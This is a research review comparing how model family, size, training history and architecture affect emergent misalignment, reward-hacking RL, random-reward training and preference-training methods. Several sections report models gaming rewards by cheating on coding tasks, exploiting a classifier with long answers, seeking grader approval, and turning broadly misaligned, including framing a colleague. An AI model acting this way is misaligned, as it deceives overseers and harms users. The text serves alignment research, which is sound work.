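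In *The Devil in the Details*, Dickson (2025) fine-tuned models from two families with 1 to 32 billion parameters. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Dickson's models gave misaligned answers well under 1% of the time, though still about ten times as often as before training, and no condition showed a significant trend with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein read the overall correlation of −0.63 (p = 0.07) as a sign that larger models were less misaligned, but they also calculate that the study had only about a 49% chance of detecting such a trend. With rates this low, a few answers can reverse a correlation.

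The results differ again with reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks became broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They used Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models at 20B and 120B. In one version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three ways to cheat. In the other, they described the cheats in the prompt and told the model not to use them.

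The documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, made the larger model in each family significantly more misaligned and left the smaller one unchanged, which looks like an effect of size. After reinforcement learning, both Olmo models had learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model had, so family mattered more than size at that stage. When the cheats were in the prompt, all four models learned to use them under most settings. Three of them became more misaligned on two of the six tests, while the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed.

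The results also depend on the seed and the control. One of the two Olmo 7B runs trained on the documents was among the most misaligned in the study, with a 65% misalignment rate on a test of whether the model would frame a colleague. Yet its overall increase in misalignment was not clearly significant, because a control that could not cheat had also become more misaligned. Golechha and colleagues describe the emergent misalignment as inconsistent across runs.

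### Training data

The choice of data explains more of the disagreement than any other factor in these studies. Insecure code made only 7 of Schreiber and Goldstein's 23 runs significantly misaligned, while medical advice did so for every open model. Chua and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B responded strongly to medical advice but showed no misalignment from insecure code. A study that uses only code will therefore find many more resistant models than one that uses medical advice.

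Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, separated the format of the training data from its content. They rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that return the advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to people asking for help. Across the models and datasets they tested, the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice format. They also measured how far each test question was from the training data in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The farther a question was from the training data, the less harmful the answer became after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

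This suggests why medical advice affects models of every size. Most test questions ask for advice or opinions, so a model fine-tuned on medical advice needs to generalise less than one fine-tuned on insecure code. Larger models may be better at generalising to questions unlike their fine-tuning data, which would produce a size threshold for code and none for advice. However, this explanation doesn't account for the correlation of 0.90 on medical data, and nobody has tested it by varying both model size and the similarity between the fine-tuning data and the test questions.

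### Length of training and early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They saved checkpoints of the open models every five steps in runs of about 40 steps, then looked for the last checkpoint at which the copies trained on insecure and secure code didn't differ significantly. In the seven runs that ended misaligned, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by that checkpoint. Stopping there kept at least 90% of the task skill in five of the seven runs.

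"Late" here refers to how much of the task the model has learned, not the number of steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 was safe only up to step 8, by which point it had already learned nearly all of the task. A difference that isn't significant may also still exist. When the researchers gave early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much more like the secure copy than the fully trained one. Early stopping had mostly hidden the problem in Qwen3-235B, which gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time under three such prompts, close to the fully trained model's 52 to 53% and far above the secure copy's 21 to 27%.

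It also failed on medical data, where misalignment appeared, on average, after only 39% of the eventual drop in training loss. No model achieved 90% of that drop while staying aligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) found a similar link when they trained mainly 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models on several datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose steadily as the training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, and none gave clearly better alignment at the same loss.

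If misalignment depends on how much a model has learned, comparing models after the same number of examples makes faster learners look more susceptible to it. Larger models may learn faster from fine-tuning, as Tan and colleagues found they do in reinforcement learning. Schreiber and Goldstein can't rule this out, because they measure task progress relative to each model's own final skill. A small model could reach 100% on that measure and still have learned less than a large one.

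### Questions, judges and damaged models

The choice of questions affects the reported rate, as the drop from 20% to 6% in the original study shows. It can also hide an effect altogether. One set of wrong maths answers in EMERGE produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight original questions but a deception shift of 0.31. For 21% of pairs among the 13 datasets, the original questions and the full benchmark gave different results for which dataset did more harm.

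Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that the usual measurements are too fragile to support the conclusions people draw from them. According to Domingues and colleagues' summary, the work found that misalignment rates change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers, and that the standard test can't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Schreiber and Goldstein's own check supports the first point. On the same 100 answers, the difference between the insecure and secure groups was 1.04 points with one judge and 0.54 with another.

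The choice of judge seems to affect the measured rate of misalignment more than the ranking of models. EMERGE's two judges, from different developers, ranked all eight models in the same order. Across fifteen combinations of thresholds, the only models to swap places were neighbours in the closely spaced middle group. A different judge could therefore explain why one study reports rates many times higher than another, but probably not why only one of them finds a trend with model size.

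Loss of capability explains little of the overall pattern. In EMERGE, shifts in the four behaviours where ignorance could look like misalignment correlate only weakly with the change in capability, with correlations no stronger than −0.27. Ministral, however, lost the most capability, and its secure-code control had a shift of 0.275, while no other control in the study exceeded 0.09. General damage may therefore explain part of why Ministral ranked first.

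### Starting alignment

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher initial alignment scores, which had more room to drop, lost more during training on insecure code (r = −0.60), even after they adjusted for size. But initial alignment did not predict the gap between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Well-aligned models therefore seem to lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, which does not show that they are more prone to emergent misalignment.

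EMERGE doesn't show the pattern either. The three best-behaved models before fine-tuning, by the average of the eight starting rates, were Qwen3.8-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-4-31B, which ranked eighth, second and seventh in susceptibility.

### What one small model would have shown

If a researcher could study only one model of about 8 billion parameters, their conclusion would depend on which of these designs they copied.

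| Design | Result on the small model | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein, insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: gaps of 0.22 and 0.18, neither significant | The effect doesn't occur |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, medical advice | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: significant misalignment | The effect is real |
| Chua and colleagues, medical advice | Qwen3-8B: 0 to 9% of answers misaligned | The effect is weak or unreliable |
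| Domingues and colleagues, 13 datasets | Qwen3-8B: average shift of 0.236 | The effect is strong and broad |
| Golechha and colleagues, synthetic documents and reinforcement learning | Olmo 3 7B: one very misaligned run, not clearly worse than its control | The effect depends on the seed |

Each result may be correct for its own model and data, but the results differ in how well they would have predicted other models. The null result on insecure code would have held for most models up to 120 billion parameters but failed badly for DeepSeek-V3.1. The positive result on medical advice would have correctly predicted the direction of the effect, though not its size, in all of Schreiber and Goldstein's other open models. The strong result on Qwen3-8B would have predicted Qwen3-32B fairly well and Qwen3.8-27B very poorly. Qwen3.8-27B, a later model from the same developer, barely changed on any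 of the 13 datasets.

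## How model family and pretraining history change the outcome

"Family" is a loose label, as the contrast between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B suggests. It covers a network design, a body of pretraining text, the order of that text in training and often some undisclosed post-training. When a method works on Qwen and fails on Llama, any of these could be the reason, and testing more families doesn't separate them. Comparing checkpoints from a single pretraining run isolates the effect of training history, because the design and size stay fixed.

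### A calibration method that changes sign

Developers usually train a reward model on the pooled judgements of many people, and people use rating scales differently. One person's 70 out of 100 may be another's 50. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after the reward model is finished. With r for the reward model's output, the method predicts person j's score for an answer as

score = α_j · r + β_j

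so each person has their own slope and offset. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, and the method therefore pulls each line towards the average one. The weight on a person's own slope is

ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

where τ² is the variance of the true slopes across people and V_j is the variance of the estimate for person j. If the two are equal, the method goes halfway. On PRISM, a set of conversations rated by people from 75 countries, this cut the error in predicting 1,394 people's scores by 8.58%, compared with using one line for everybody. The gain was positive for all three base reward models that Raj tried, which came from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

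The sign change comes from a side experiment. The HelpSteer2 dataset contains scores for five qualities of each answer but doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated the qualities as if they were five raters. Each model learned to predict either coherence or verbosity scores. The table shows how much calibration then reduced the error in predicting coherence.

| Model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
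|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | +42.2% | +43.2% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | +20.0% | +41.8% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −109.8% | +43.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171.2% | +42.5% |

A figure of −171% means that calibration made the error 2.7 times as large.

In the right-hand column, models with no training on coherence gained 42 to 43%, as much as Phi-3 did with that training, so the gain seems to require no knowledge of coherence. Correcting the offset may be enough to produce it. On PRISM, the offset alone accounted for a gain of 7.46%, and Raj found that this part of the gain appears even with shuffled rewards. The Phi-3 result is therefore poor evidence that Phi-3 learned something Llama couldn't. The harm that training on coherence did to Llama and Yi still needs explaining.

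After that training, each of the two models gave nearly the same prediction for every answer, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.32, against 0.47 for Mistral. The variance of a fitted slope is inversely proportional to the variance of the predictions, so with the same number of ratings, the variance of Llama's slope would be about four times that of Mistral's. Raj treats the narrow range of predictions as a symptom and doesn't claim that it caused the reversal.

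The experiment also doesn't show a difference between families, because only Phi-3 had repeated runs (five seeds) and the four models range from 8 to 34 billion parameters. Phi-3.5-MoE, a relative of Phi-3-medium, came out at −59%, though with a narrower adapter, while a smaller Llama gained in the main experiment. Raj also used calibrated rewards to relabel preference pairs and then trained models on them with DPO. This test is much closer to ordinary preference training, and accuracy on pairs from new people rose in both families, by 8.8 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (one seed) and by 12.9 on Mistral-7B-Instruct (the mean of seven).

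### One recipe on Qwen and Gemma

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) turns examples of good answers into a reward. Its method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers: a larger model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions and its length. A logistic classifier learns to distinguish the examples from the model's own answers. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is one of the examples. GRPO trains the model on this reward while the classifier keeps learning from the model's latest answers.

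The researchers developed the recipe on Qwen2.5-3B and then applied it to Gemma 3 4B, starting from the instruction-tuned version of each. They trained both models on 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written for either adults or children. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model.

| Win rate against the model's own starting version | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 4B |
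|---|---|---|
| SFT on the examples | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning on the two ratings alone | 73.8% | 75.9% |

In the bottom rows, PARED beats simply maximising the ratings by 12 points on Qwen but trails it by 14 on Gemma. Both gaps are far larger than the noise from the limited number of test prompts, although the published intervals leave out variation between training runs. A study that tested only one of these models would therefore have recommended a different method depending on which model it used.

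PARED itself transferred better than it appears to in the table. Adding it after SFT raised the odds of winning by a factor of 1.6 on both models, from 3.8 to 6.0 on Qwen and from 1.0 to 1.6 on Gemma. Gemma's much lower final score therefore comes from SFT, which helped Qwen a great deal but had no measurable effect on Gemma. The matching factors are partly a coincidence, however, because PARED improved answers for both audiences on Qwen, while nearly all of the improvement on Gemma was in answers for children.

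Without SFT, PARED helped Qwen but hardly changed Gemma's win rate. Limited room for improvement can't fully explain this, because reinforcement learning on the two ratings raised Gemma's win rate to 75.9%. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between each model's answers and the examples on the eight features. It fell by about 69% for Qwen and by 10% for Gemma, so Gemma had barely begun to learn the behavior that PARED rewards. This could reflect a real difference between the model families, or training settings that suited Qwen better, since both models used the same schedule.

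The starting checkpoint also affected how training went wrong. In one version of the experiment, the classifier stopped learning once reinforcement learning began. Qwen after SFT then exploited the classifier's bias toward long answers. Its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and its win rate ended at 58.1%, below the 79.0% it had before. Without SFT, Qwen's answers did not grow in this way, and its win rate reached 67.0%. The two models differed only in the SFT, which used 4,000 examples.

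### Beneficial traits on three open models

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported one of the broadest positive results in alignment training. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in which the reward depended on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on ordinary data with the same compute. The model trained on the difficult conversations scored higher on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. When the added conversations were all about health, scores still improved on 17 tests of other subjects.

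OpenAI hasn't published the training data or the environments. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, December 2026) rebuilt the experiment with open materials and reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B. Training improved the traits in subjects the model hadn't trained on, raised scores on alignment benchmarks, and made the model harder to push into a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

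Samyani and Jozdien suggest two reasons. Newer models may have less room to improve, and synthetic conversations that improve an older model may not be good enough for a newer one. Both are plausible, and the first would be easy to check by comparing the share of each model's existing failures that training removed. Another possible explanation is that every run used the same learning rate and 100 training steps, which may have suited GPT-OSS-20B best. OpenAI also made GPT-OSS-20B, so the model that reproduced OpenAI's result may share training data or methods with the original. Because the three models differ in all these ways, the replication can't show what makes a model respond, though it does show that the effect isn't peculiar to OpenAI's private data.

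Another result involving OpenAI didn't carry over to an open model. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for reward-seeking, in which a model comes to pursue its grader's approval instead of the intended task. They took checkpoints from different stages of reinforcement learning, used synthetic documents to teach them what the grader and another authority each prefer, and tracked whose preferences the models followed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried this on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from OpenAI's models in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the null result has at least two possible explanations.

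### How a random reward can raise a score

The most closely studied difference between model families comes from training on maths problems with a reward for each correct answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues replaced that reward with a coin flip. Scores on maths tests still rose for Qwen2.5-Math, while Llama and OLMo models gained little. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) review later explanations of this result and test them on OLMo.

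Any improvement from random rewards is surprising, because the average GRPO update is zero. GRPO gives each answer in a group an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 get advantages of +1, −1, +1, −1, and training makes the first and third more likely. If coin flips set the rewards, the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 is just as likely and gives the opposite update, so the two cancel on average.

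The size of the updates is not zero, though. For a group of G answers, Mao and colleagues prove that the raw update has

average = 0 and covariance = (a / G) · F

where a is a constant that depends only on the coin flips (0.875 for four answers) and F is the Fisher matrix, a measure of how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to each possible change in its parameters. Random rewards push the model in random directions, and the pushes are largest in the directions that change its answers most. Those directions depend on the model and on the prompts. In practice the optimiser transforms the updates further, so the formula describes only the raw gradient.

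Updates that average to zero can still change the average score, because opposite updates don't always change the score by equal amounts. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so a few lucky runs are enough to make the average change positive.

### Contamination, clipping and starting accuracy

If the pretraining data included the test questions, training with random rewards may be enough to bring out memorised answers. Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found signs of such contamination in Qwen 2.5. They also generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. On these, correct rewards produced lasting gains, while random and incorrect ones did not. Yan and colleagues traced the effect inside the network and argued that middle layers retrieve the memorised answers and later layers adapt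 to them. This is good evidence about particular benchmarks, but memorised answers can't explain every case, because Mao and colleagues saw large gains on problems they had generated from templates. However, their OLMo-2 checkpoints had trained on similar school-maths problems, so they had learned the type of problem even if not the answers.

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping causes the gains. Clipping in GRPO removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update, often 20%. With that setting, the limit for a token at 1% is 1.2%, while the limit for a token at 90% is 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones and may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which in Qwen's case could be a good way of solving maths problems. But Chen and colleagues argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation*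 that this bias doesn't explain the gains, and Shao and colleagues saw occasional successes with clipping switched off. In an early set of runs by Mao and colleagues, clipping never took effect, yet 5 of the 15 runs with random rewards and four answers per question gained more than ten points.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's starting accuracy. A random reward does harm when it reinforces a wrong answer. In a group of four answers, a model that is right 10% of the time will have 1.8 wrong answers rewarded on average, while one that is right 90% of the time will have 0.2. Stronger models should therefore be harmed less and improve more often. If so, differences between families would largely reflect how good each model already is at the task.

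Random rewards can also serve as a negative control for contamination. Ettinger and colleagues used them this way on Olmo 3, and its benchmark scores did not improve, which is some evidence that those benchmarks were not contaminated. Random rewards can still change Olmo 3's performance, however. Mao and colleagues trained a late checkpoint of the 7B model on their generated problems eight times with random rewards. Four runs ended higher than they began, at 54% to 90%, and the other four ended lower, at 27.5% or less.

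### Two checkpoints, the same answers and the same coin flips

Starting accuracy affects the answers a model produces, so one way to test Chen and colleagues' explanation is to give two models identical answers. Mao and colleagues did this with two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. One came from the end of main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The other was trained on 5 billion more, from the start of mid-training, a short final stage with a higher share of curated and task-focused text. The two have the same architecture and size, and the later one had only 0.13% more training, but that extra text included school-maths problems, and the learning-rate schedule changed at the same point.

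Each checkpoint produced four answers to each of 500 generated maths problems, and the researchers assigned rewards by coin flip. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers. Within a set, both checkpoints were trained on the same tokens with the same rewards in the same order, and their LoRA matrices started from the same values. The loss had no clipping and no KL penalty. The researchers ran this procedure 16 times, with new answers and coin flips each time, for a total of 64 training runs, and tested every model on 200 other problems.

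They scored the results in two ways. The standard method searches the model's whole output for the answer. But these checkpoints often answer a question and then generate another, and the standard method may pick up a number from that extra text. The alternative method ignores everything after the next "Question:".

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Average change, standard scoring | Average change, alternative scoring |
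|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | +0.6 | −12.7 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | +4.5 | +23.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | +2.9 | −20.3 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | +13.7 | +24.8 |

With the same answers and the same rewards, the later checkpoint improved more on average in every comparison. Each pair also had the same number of wrong answers that happened to be rewarded, so that number can't explain the difference, and something about the checkpoint itself must matter.

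The standard scores alone give rather weak support for this. The average gain of 4.5 points depends almost entirely on one run that ended at 80%, and without that run it would be 0.4. Nine of the 16 runs in that group got worse. One of six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, with the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint's score changed more in either direction (p = 0.044). Even that result partly reflects the starting scores, because the earlier checkpoint began at 2.5% and could hardly fall, while the later one began at 13.5%.

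The alternative scoring makes the contrast much clearer and also changes its meaning. By this measure, the later checkpoint, which was the one that improved, began at 14.5%, compared with 41.5% for the earlier one. After training, the later checkpoint averaged 38 to 39%, still slightly below the earlier one's starting score. Random rewards may therefore have changed how the later checkpoint presented its answers at least as much as how well it could calculate. The share of its answers with a clearly marked final result fell from 93.5% to about half. Formatting distorted Li's scores at 3B in a similar way. The researchers chose the alternative rule before training but didn't validate it, and they planned no tests with it.

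So the experiment is good evidence that two checkpoints of one model can respond differently to identical training. The size of the difference and how much of it concerns mathematics depend on the scoring.

### Reachability

Mao and colleagues propose a name for what differs between such checkpoints. Let θ₀ be a starting checkpoint and J its score on a task. Fix a training budget B and a set of allowed training procedures, including what information they may use. The checkpoint's reachability is

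Reach_B(θ₀) = the highest value, over all allowed procedures A, of the average of J( A_B(θ₀) )

where A_B(θ₀) is the model that procedure A produces within the budget and the average is over random seeds. Subtracting the current score J(θ₀) gives the improvement that training could achieve. Nobody can try every procedure, but any single one gives a lower bound. If random-reward training is among the allowed procedures, its average gain can't exceed the reachable gain.

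The definition is useful because checkpoints with the same current score can respond differently to training. Two early OLMo-2 checkpoints, at 462 and 839 billion tokens, both scored 3.5% on the generated problems. After 500 steps of training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best run from the later checkpoint reached 55%. In the equation that separated procedure from model, this whole difference is interaction, because the checkpoints had equal scores before training. The difference appeared with all four seeds, although four pairs of runs are too few for a significant result.

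Across the whole of OLMo-2's training, the researchers describe three stages:

| Checkpoint | Average gain with correct answers rewarded | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 3,896 billion tokens | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | about +86 | +26.8 |

The stages are called dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave a similar order, with training on full worked solutions becoming effective at earlier checkpoints than training on solutions with the numbers hidden. This suggests that the pattern isn't specific to reinforcement learning. That comparison is only qualitative, because the two kinds of training had different budgets and the SFT results for individual seeds weren't available.

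The last stage is much less orderly than its name implies. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded ten points at only three. The paper's charts mostly show the best run at each checkpoint, which makes the progression look smoother than the averages do. The averages are the better guide because reachability is defined as an average over seeds.

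How well a checkpoint responds to reward training also depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, training with correct rewards brought OLMo-2 to 97.5% on questions about where invented people live, but to only 8.5% on maths. A checkpoint therefore can't be called easy to train in general, and its failure to respond on one task is little evidence of how it would respond on another.

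### How much of a family effect is history

The same group also compared three model families, again using coin-flip rewards. They replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem and the surrounding layout. They tested the models on real maths problems.

| Model | Runs | Starting score | Average final score | Runs that gained over 10 points |
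|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 44.3% | 50.8% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 25.5% | 16.6% | 1 |
| OLMo-2 7B, late in mid-training | 32 | 20.5% | 17.5% | 4 |

On average, Qwen again gained and the other two models lost, but final scores ranged from 0% to 91.5% across Qwen runs and from 1% to 64% across Llama runs. Four of eight Qwen runs made a large gain, compared with one of eight Llama runs. If both models had the same chance of a large gain, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a quarter of the time. A study with one run per family could easily find Llama ahead.

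When the researchers also removed the instruction, none of the 32 OLMo-2 runs moved by more than ten points, whereas 16 had with the instruction in place. The training prompts therefore seem to matter, as does the model's familiarity with them, which comes from pretraining. The researchers also drew the two sets of random tokens slightly differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

Training history can produce differences as large as those attributed to family. The averages for Qwen and Llama moved 15 points apart in the experiment with random tokens. OLMo-2's mid-training checkpoints, which share one architecture and size, differed by up to 39 points in their average response to random rewards on real questions. The two figures come from different prompts, so the comparison is rough. The claim that OLMo doesn't respond to random rewards is true of only some OLMo-2 checkpoints.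 Responses may well vary in the same way within Llama and Qwen, whose developers release few or no intermediate checkpoints.

The OLMo experiments show that pretraining history alone can cause a large difference in how models respond to training, but they don't show how much network design adds. None of the results above give the share of family effects that is due to history. Measuring that share would require training several network designs on several bodies of text, in every combination, and then aligning them all in the same way.

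The mixture of text, the amount of school maths in it and the learning rate all changed between the two OLMo-2 checkpoints, and any of these could have made the later one more responsive. Tests on two other models don't settle which it was. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, responded to correct rewards at its last tested checkpoint but hardly at all to random ones. Olmo 3 showed its large random-reward gains later in mid-training than OLMo-2 had.

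### From correct answers to preferences

Most of this evidence doesn't come from preference training in the strict sense. The OLMo and Qwen experiments rewarded correct answers or assigned rewards by coin flip. Trait training scored conversations against written criteria, and PARED learned its reward from examples. Raj's study concerns human ratings, but its sign change appeared in the calibration of a reward model, before any policy had been trained on it. Only the DPO runs of Raj and of Wiliński and colleagues trained on pairs of answers.

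Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same kind of update as the maths experiments, but with a less reliable reward. Raj's main reward model matched 64% of the choices made by people it hadn't trained on, compared with 50% by chance. A model that responds strongly to random updates could therefore show gains during RLHF that have little to do with human preferences. The comparison is limited because a reward model's errors are systematic. It may consistently score long answers too highly, as PARED's classifier did, and such errors add up over many updates, whereas random errors tend to cancel.

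For DPO there is a mathematical reason to expect less from random labels. Let Δ be β times the gap between the two log-ratios, the quantity inside DPO's loss. If a coin flip decides which answer counts as preferred, the average loss on a pair is

−½ · log σ(Δ) − ½ · log σ(−Δ)

| Δ | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.81 |
| 2 or −2 | 1.13 |

When labels are random, the average DPO loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where training starts, so the average gradient pulls Δ back whenever it moves away. Reinforcement learning with coin-flip rewards and no KL penalty has no such pull, so the model can drift a long way. The spurious gains seen on maths should therefore be rarer with DPO, but neither Raj nor Wiliński and colleagues tested this by training on random labels.

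The dependence on the starting checkpoint probably does carry over. On Qwen2.5-3B, Wiliński and colleagues ran DPO with the expert examples as preferred answers and the model's own answers as rejected ones. When DPO started from the instruction-tuned model, the resulting model won 46.9% of comparisons with that instruction-tuned model, which is no improvement. When DPO started after SFT, the resulting model won 82.0%, against 79.0% for SFT alone. Most of the difference between the two DPO results comes from SFT, and a three-point gain is within the noise. DPO therefore contributed little from either checkpoint, and these runs can't show whether its contribution differed between them. The shared-answer design would work well for testing this, because DPO already trains on fixed answers and two checkpoints can use exactly the same pairs. The 64 runs on OLMo-2 took about 17 GPU-hours.

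## What architecture and internal representations contribute

The OLMo checkpoints share a network design but differ in training history. To isolate architecture, an experiment would instead pretrain two designs from scratch on the same text in the same order, with the same tokenizer and about the same number of parameters. A different tokenizer alone would change SimPO's loss, which divides by the number of tokens. The experiment would then give both models the same preference training, with several seeds and a separate learning-rate search for each. It would also have to train corresponding parts of both networks, which is difficult when the parts differ.

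### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid after the same DPO

The comparison that comes closest is between Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B. Merrill and colleagues put the hybrid through Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages, with identical data for DPO. These are some of the scores before and after DPO:

| Test | Olmo 3 | Gain | Olmo Hybrid | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 → 79.6 | +14.5 | 66.7 → 72.9 | +6.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 6.7 → 23.5 | +16.8 | 6.7 → 10.1 | +3.4 |
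| BBH (varied reasoning) | 51.0 → 69.3 | +18.3 | 47.3 → 57.3 | +10.0 |
| HumanEvalPlus (programming) | 69.8 → 72.9 | +3.1 | 69.2 → 75.1 | +5.9 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 21.8 → 43.3 | +21.5 | 25.6 → 56.3 | +30.7 |

Across all 15 tests, DPO raised the average score by 8.0 points for Olmo 3 and 5.7 for the hybrid. The hybrid gained less than half as much as Olmo 3 on each of the four maths tests, but more on chat and on all three programming tests. Headroom can't explain the maths results, because the two models started within two points of each other on all four tests. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the gap there amounts to about four questions, but the gap on MATH is harder to attribute to chance.

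This interaction looks real, but architecture may not be the cause. The hybrid also had a slightly different mid-training mix, twice the mid-training batch size, a different method for extending it to long texts and some new SFT data. Ai2 had developed the recipe on dense models, which may have favoured Olmo 3. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* suggests that the hybrid is different enough as a student model to need different teacher models, since much of the post-training data comes from other models. For example, 125,000 of Olmo 3's DPO pairs contrast an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

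Measurement error is another possible cause. Merrill and colleagues found that the hybrid's scores dropped steeply unless they changed two settings in the software that generates answers. They suspect that rounding errors build up in the recurrent state from token to token. Such errors would do the most damage in long answers, which competition maths requires.

Merrill and colleagues also have models that would allow a cleaner test. They pretrained networks at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and varied only the component that combines information across tokens. The designs included a transformer, two hybrids and two pure recurrent networks, including the state-space model Mamba2. Running DPO on the 1B versions would compare state-space models with transformers directly, although their parameter counts don't match exactly. The 7B comparison did not include safety, so a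 study could also start there, for example by measuring sycophantic agreement (going along with the user), which more than doubled in Olmo 3 7B after DPO.

### Why Qwen3.8-27B barely changed in EMERGE

Architecture is also a possible cause of EMERGE's strangest result, Qwen3.8-27B's average shift of 0.001. The model's rate of misaligned answers went from 13.5% to 13.7%.

Domingues and colleagues think the null result may be due to where LoRA was applied. Each layer of this model has an MLP, which processes each token separately, and a part that combines information across tokens. LoRA changed the MLPs in all 64 layers, but it changed the token-combining part in only the 16 layers that use attention. In the other 48, that part is recurrent and stayed frozen. If this explanation is right, the null result is due to the adapter and isn't evidence that the model resists misalignment.

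Two results give reason to doubt this. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, so an adapter doesn't need to reach most of the network. The same placement also had a large effect in a smaller Qwen hybrid. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) fine-tuned two small hybrids on school maths with LoRA in different components, as reported in *Where Should LoRA Go?* Qwen3.5-0.8B alternates recurrent and attention layers, while Falcon-H1-0.5B runs both side by side in every block. The table gives the change in GSM8K score in points.

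| LoRA placed in | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Falcon-H1-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | +10.2 | +17.2 |
| MLPs | +8.6 | +12.5 |
| Recurrent part | −14.8 | +8.6 |
| Attention and MLPs (as in EMERGE) | −14.8 | +10.9 |
| Recurrent part and MLPs | −9.4 | +12.5 |
| Everything | +7.8 | +12.1 |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of the layers determines how a hybrid responds, but the Qwen results in their table are too erratic to support this. Training the attention layers or the MLPs alone helped, but training both together did harm. Adding the recurrent layers turned that loss into a gain, even though training them alone was harmful. Each cell in the table uses one seed and at most 256 test questions, so unstable training explains these results at least as well. The two models also differ in family and type of recurrent layer, as well as in layer arrangement. The table does show that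 LoRA can change a Qwen hybrid's behaviour a lot without modifying the recurrent layers.

The learning rate may matter more. Borobia and colleagues used a rate 20 times as high as EMERGE's, though EMERGE partly compensated by multiplying its adapter's output by a larger factor (11.3 against 2). Domingues and colleagues report that the adapters converged and were active during testing, but a loss can level off after falling very little. Qwen3.8-27B's capability, coherence and refusal rate hardly changed either, as one would expect if the training had done almost nothing. The model's age may also matter, since Gemma-4-31B, the other recent release, had the second-smallest shift despite being a dense transformer.

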